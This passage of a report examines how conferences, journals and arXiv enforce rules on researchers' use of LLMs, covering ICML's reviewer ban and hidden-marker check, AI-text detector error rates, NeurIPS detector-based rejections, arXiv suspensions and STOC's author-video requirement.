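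ICML introduced its ban under unusually good conditions. Reviewers knew exactly which rule applied to them, had said they could accept it, and had to affirm that they had followed it. They also risked a penalty. Agarwal and colleagues say that the hidden-phrase check was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and the organisers eventually rejected 497 papers because of it. A typical journal has a paragraph on its website and no check. The ACM code experiment, which found no detectable effect, only gave people a document to read. The ICML trial cannot separate the effects of the rule's wording, the reminders and the penalty, so an editor who copied only the wording might get a much smaller effect.

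Other features of ICML probably made reviewers less likely to follow the ban. Machine-learning researchers know LLMs well, have easy access to them and were reviewing for a conference whose submissions had nearly quadrupled in three years. Historians with one manuscript to review and little interest in chatbots might be more likely to follow a ban, though there would also be less AI use to prevent.

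The randomised reviewers were all content with either rule, so they were not typical even of ICML reviewers. The trial did not directly measure the effect on the one-third of reviewers who preferred the permissive rule. Under a universal ban, such as ICML's in 2025, they would have had the most AI use to give up and the least sympathy with the rule, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller than 12.8 points.

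ICML's results are hardest to generalize from reviewers to authors. A reviewer who gives up an LLM loses some time on an unpaid task, while an author may lose fluent English, working code or a publication. Most rules for authors also permit AI and call for disclosure. A person can obey a ban by doing nothing, but to disclose AI use they must remember what they did and describe it. ICML tested no disclosure rule, so its results are at best indirect evidence about the rules that most researchers face.

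Journals could test those rules with little effort. A publisher that plans to add a question about AI to its submission form could first introduce it at a random half of its journals, then compare disclosure rates and the amount of AI-generated text between the two groups for six months before extending it to the rest. Conferences are already testing the use of AI itself. NeurIPS 2026 is randomly assigning volunteers to review without an LLM, with one they can use freely, or with one that guides them through set steps. Because everyone in it volunteered, that experiment should show more about how AI affects reviews than about whether reviewers obey a rule they would rather not follow.

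## Can the rules be enforced?

ICML could penalise reviewers who broke its ban because it had a way to catch some of them. Most journals and conferences have no such check. The main tool available to them for finding undeclared AI use is the AI-text detector, which is now good at recognising text an LLM wrote from scratch but poor at judging how much a person contributed.

### How accurate are the detectors?

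*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tests five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. The researchers started with 3,499 reviews that people wrote for computer science conferences in 2017 or earlier, years before ChatGPT. They then had LLMs produce reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. In some cases, the LLM was given only the paper and the reviewing instructions. In others, it expanded a person's main points into a full review or polished a finished review without changing its content.

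The table gives the share of reviews that each detector labelled as AI-generated, using the more recent models in the study. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products, and Fast-DetectGPT was the best of the three free detectors.

| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| By an LLM with basic instructions | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| By an LLM with detailed instructions | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
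| By an LLM from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| By a person, then polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| By a person alone | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The two commercial detectors caught more than 95% of the fully AI-written reviews. But they also labelled about 3% of the reviews that an LLM had polished as AI-generated, even though both can label a review "mixed". The error rate depended on which model did the polishing. For Pangram, it was 0.5% with GPT-5 and 5.5% with Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Reviews that an LLM had translated led to similar errors, but corrections like those Grammarly makes did not.

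An error rate of 3% is serious at a large conference. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If every one complied with the rules, the number of false accusations at two error rates would be:

75,000 × 0.1% = 75

75,000 × 3% = 2,250

The second figure is a worst case, because it assumes that every reviewer had an LLM polish the review. If 30% did so, which the rules allowed, and 20% broke the rules by having an LLM write the whole review, then at Pangram's rates the conference would catch about 14,700 offenders and accuse about 700 innocent reviewers. Roughly one accusation in 22 would be false. That share rises when fewer reviewers break the rules. If only 2% did, the conference would still accuse about 700 innocent reviewers but catch only about 1,500 offenders, so nearly a third of its accusations would be false.

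### Why a polishing rule is harder to enforce than a ban

Under a complete ban, any sign of an LLM in the text is evidence of a breach, so an accusation is false only if a person wrote the review unaided. Pangram flagged no unaided reviews in this test. Its maker reports a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000, which would mean seven or eight false accusations in 75,000 reviews. The main problem with enforcing a ban this way is missed breaches. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, so most reviewers who used an LLM only for polishing would go undetected.

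To enforce a rule that allows polishing but forbids drafting, conference organisers need to know where a review's ideas came from, and its wording is weak evidence of that. If a reviewer reads a paper, lists its faults and has an LLM turn the list into prose, the judgements are the reviewer's, but the AI-text detector Pangram will almost certainly label the review as AI. Saha and colleagues think such cases have inflated a widely reported estimate by Pangram's maker that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026.

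Reviewers can also accidentally break a rule that allows them to use LLMs only to polish the wording of their reviews. LLMs sometimes added new criticisms when asked only to improve the language, especially if the reviewer had also uploaded the paper or hadn't told the model not to change the content.

A ban is easier to enforce, but that alone is a poor reason to choose one. The ICML trial found no improvement in reviews under its ban, and forbidding reviewers to polish their writing with AI most disadvantages those who work in a second language.

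### Penalties so far

ICML's organisers hid a marker in each paper instead of using detectors. The marker could carry over into a review written by an LLM, and a person checked every review this flagged. Agarwal and colleagues report that the check found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 people who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers.

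The organisers calculated a one in 10,000 chance that the method had wrongly flagged even one review. To keep that chance so low, they accepted that they would miss most breaches. In the survey after the conference, more than a fifth of the reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM.

The penalty also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. A doctoral student might have lost a publication because a supervisor took a shortcut in reviewing someone else's work. The threat of having their own papers rejected gives reviewers a strong reason to comply, and a conference has few other ways to punish unpaid volunteers, but removing the offending reviewers would have been fairer to their co-authors.

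NeurIPS did use a detector, for a small track of papers that argue for a position. Authors could use AI in their research, but only for copy-editing or similar minor changes to the paper itself. The chairs divided each of the 969 submissions into passages of about 100 words and calculated the share that Pangram flagged. NeurIPS rejected 178 papers (18.4%) on these grounds:

- 77 papers had a score of at least 90%.
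- 79 had a score of at least 80%, and there was other evidence, such as an author with another rejected submission.
- 22 had a score of at least 50%, and the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% with no other evidence against them. Their authors could try to show that they had complied.

In the last group of rejections, authors who admitted using AI could score up to 80% without being penalised, while those who denied it could have their paper rejected at 50%. The policy that authors saw beforehand did not mention these thresholds, so the thresholds can't have influenced what authors declared that year, but they might if NeurIPS announced them in advance.

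The chairs tested the detector, Pangram, before relying on it. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects reached a score of 50%. The chairs also tried a dozen kinds of AI use, including proofreading and translation, on ten passages, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses. With only ten passages, though, a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten.

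Saha and colleagues nevertheless say their results need not contradict the NeurIPS decisions. A 5,000-word paper has about 50 passages of roughly 100 words each. If each passage had an independent 3% chance of a false flag, one or two false flags would be typical, and 25 would be almost impossible. The independence assumption is weak, because an author whose style resembles an LLM's in one paragraph probably writes that way throughout. Such an author could get a high score without breaking the rule. The 77 papers with the highest scores had no ordinary right of appeal.

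ICLR used detectors more cautiously in 2026, only to select papers for closer inspection. It said it would reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it, and it treats invented references as a breach of its code of ethics, but it acted only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence. Requiring evidence protects honest authors, but it makes the disclosure rule hard to apply on its own. A reviewer can prove that a reference is false, but a paper that an LLM wrote without obvious mistakes may contain no concrete evidence.

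The longest penalty comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked an LLM's output. The examples quoted by 404 Media include invented references and a leftover LLM instruction to fill in a table "with the real numbers from your experiments". After the ban, authors would have to get their papers accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting them.

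arXiv had softened its terms somewhat by July. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement and that only some will need peer-reviewed papers first, typically three. All co-authors normally share responsibility, but arXiv would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration posted a bad paper.

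Critics doubt that arXiv can apply the ban consistently. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), the integrity researcher Reese Richardson points to an estimate that thousands of papers with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. Richardson argues that if they pursue only a few, the risk of punishment may be too low to deter anyone.

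### Error, breach or misconduct?

None of these penalties requires a finding of misconduct, which under the US federal definition would require at least recklessness. Agarwal and colleagues report only that the reviewers used an LLM after agreeing not to, and say they are not judging the reviewers' intentions.

*AI in research* argues against treating every AI-related problem as misconduct. This is persuasive for language help, since the same edit can require disclosure at one journal and not at another. Science Editor takes the opposite view of undeclared AI use, arguing that hiding what AI did misrepresents how the authors did the research. That argument is more convincing when AI did the analysis than when it corrected the grammar.

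In a *China Youth Daily* article by Wang (2026), *AI让论文更好写，学术诚信如何"不掉链子"*, the Chinese legal scholar Gao Yandong proposes a test that separates these cases fairly well: whether AI replaced substantial work that the author should have done, and whether this misled anyone. Polishing normally passes, but if it changes the meaning of an argument, the author has to check the text again.

Invented references are harder to classify. The economist Jim Miller, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, considers them a mistake that deserves the equivalent of a speeding ticket. Dietterich thinks that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". How serious the offence is depends largely on what the authors failed to check. One false reference among sixty, in a background paragraph, may be carelessness. A results table full of a model's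 placeholder numbers leaves the paper without evidence, and an author who submits it has at best been reckless about reporting invented data. Yet arXiv's announcement sets the same one-year ban for both.

At ICML, the programme chairs, the integrity chair or an oversight committee investigates suspected breaches of the conference's own rules. Employers investigate misconduct, because they can demand laboratory records and discipline staff. Cases sometimes pass from one body to another. Sigurðsson says that arXiv would generally notify the institutions concerned if people were added to a paper without their knowledge, as happens with some fabricated papers.

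A conference can reasonably reject a paper on weaker evidence than a university needs to dismiss someone, because the author can submit the paper elsewhere. But the consequences may outlast the rejection, since ICML collects the names of people who have violated its ethics standards and may share them with other conferences, journals and organisations that ask. A detector score should not be enough to put someone on such a list. Gao would require sufficient evidence and a chance for the accused to explain before any punishment. Wang describes a student with an AI score of 70% who asked which sentences came from AI and what the proof was, information that a detector often cannot provide.

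### Penalising false content, whatever its source

One alternative is to punish false statements regardless of how they were produced. ICLR forbids false claims and fabricated data "whether or not" people use LLMs. An editor can show an author that a cited paper does not exist without establishing whether a chatbot or a person invented it. Under this approach, writers who have an unusual style or are working in a second language face no extra risk of a false accusation.

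Software can easily find most suspected cases, as the *Lancet* count of invented references showed, but people still have to confirm them and hear appeals. Journals seem unlikely to do this, since nearly all the papers flagged in that count remained uncorrected. Comparing the number of invented references on arXiv before and after May 2026 could show whether a ban deters authors, although better models would also reduce the number.

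Improvements in LLMs are less of a problem for reference checks than for detectors. If LLMs stop inventing references, the checks will find fewer offenders because there will be less harm to find. But reference checks cannot protect a confidential manuscript, and they do little to catch a misleading summary of a real paper, which takes an expert to recognise.

### Asking for records of the work

NeurIPS required an online version history for each of the 123 papers it gave another chance. The authors had to identify one version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's largest edits, and the final one. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. NeurIPS expects such records to become standard.

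The chairs placed the burden of proof on authors because they thought the research community should not have to bear the consequences of fine distinctions between responsible and irresponsible AI use. That is reasonable if authors know in advance what records to keep. The 2026 policy asked for a statement on AI use but did not mention a version history, so someone who had drafted a paper offline could have complied fully and been unable to prove it. In the Oxford University Press survey, only about a third of researchers kept records of their AI use.

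Chinese editors ask for different records. Wu Di, an editor at *Keji Tongbao*, told Wang that the journal treats a detector's result only as a reason to look further. If something seems wrong, the editors request the original data, images and analysis code, and a statement on AI use. The editors can then check the results themselves, which matters more for an experimental paper than knowing who drafted each paragraph.

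Keeping records takes authors time and may expose confidential data, and someone has to read them. There is also little evidence on how well they work. NeurIPS reports testing its detector, but it reports no test of whether its chairs can tell a compliant version history from a non-compliant one. A version history can show when a sentence appeared, but not whether the author got the idea from a chatbot before typing it.

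### Supplying the tool

A conference could also provide its own LLM for reviewers and log their requests. The organisers would control where the manuscripts went, and they could see whether a reviewer had asked for an explanation of a proof or for a complete review. The tool could block forbidden requests, which would help reviewers who are unsure of the rules.

For its 2026 edition, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors optional feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini that checked their mathematics. Only the authors and the organisers of the programme could see the results. For 2027, STOC is exploring private tools for both authors and reviewers.

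Neither of these has yet tested whether logging can enforce the rules. The conference would have to pay for the computing and protect the logs, which would show what each reviewer had failed to understand. Some reviewers might ask fewer useful questions if they knew the organisers could read them. The log would also cover only the official tool, so the conference would still have to trust reviewers not to use another chatbot. A good free tool would remove one reason to do so.

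### Having authors explain the work

STOC 2027 lets authors use LLMs as much as they like, provided they disclose substantial use, and asks them to show that they understand the result. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and that a conference is of little use if speakers can't answer basic questions about their own work.

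Every STOC submission needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

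This comes closer than any detector to testing what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant. Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?* describes a similar view from the management scholar Anna Morgan-Thomas, who holds that authors should be able to explain, justify, reconstruct and revise every claim AI helped shape.

The video requirement takes considerable time. The public list of STOC submissions contains 1,665 papers. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one person watched each video. Authors also have to prepare and record them. Because the conference can reject a paper for a poor talk, the rule may disadvantage people who speak English hesitantly, including some who used AI to improve their written English. Authors can ask the chair for an exception.

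The conference also changed rules that were hard to enforce. It publishes all submissions, so a reviewer who gives one to an LLM no longer discloses confidential work, although the STOC call still requires the author's consent. It also makes authors' names public, which makes authors answerable for their papers but may lead reviewers to favour famous researchers.

Finally, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. The total still doubled, from about 800 in each of the two previous years to slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. Submissions might have risen further without the new rules, since ICLR's tripled in a year. A limit at arXiv has had a similarly unclear effect. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced it on 1 October as a stopgap, after a record 40,363 submissions in September led to almost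 9,000 support requests. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv then received 42,000 papers in October. Such limits restrain the most prolific authors, but submissions can still rise if more people each submit one or two papers.

STOC calls its new policies experiments, and authors will not learn its decisions until 1 February 2027. STOC has not yet shown that reviewers can tell from a video whether someone understands a proof. Authors can choose what to explain in a recorded talk and rehearse it, and only one of them has to appear. A short live conversation would be harder to prepare for, because a reviewer could ask why a particular step is necessary or what happens if an assumption fails. The committee could not hold these conversations for 1,665 papers, but it could for those it was about to accept.
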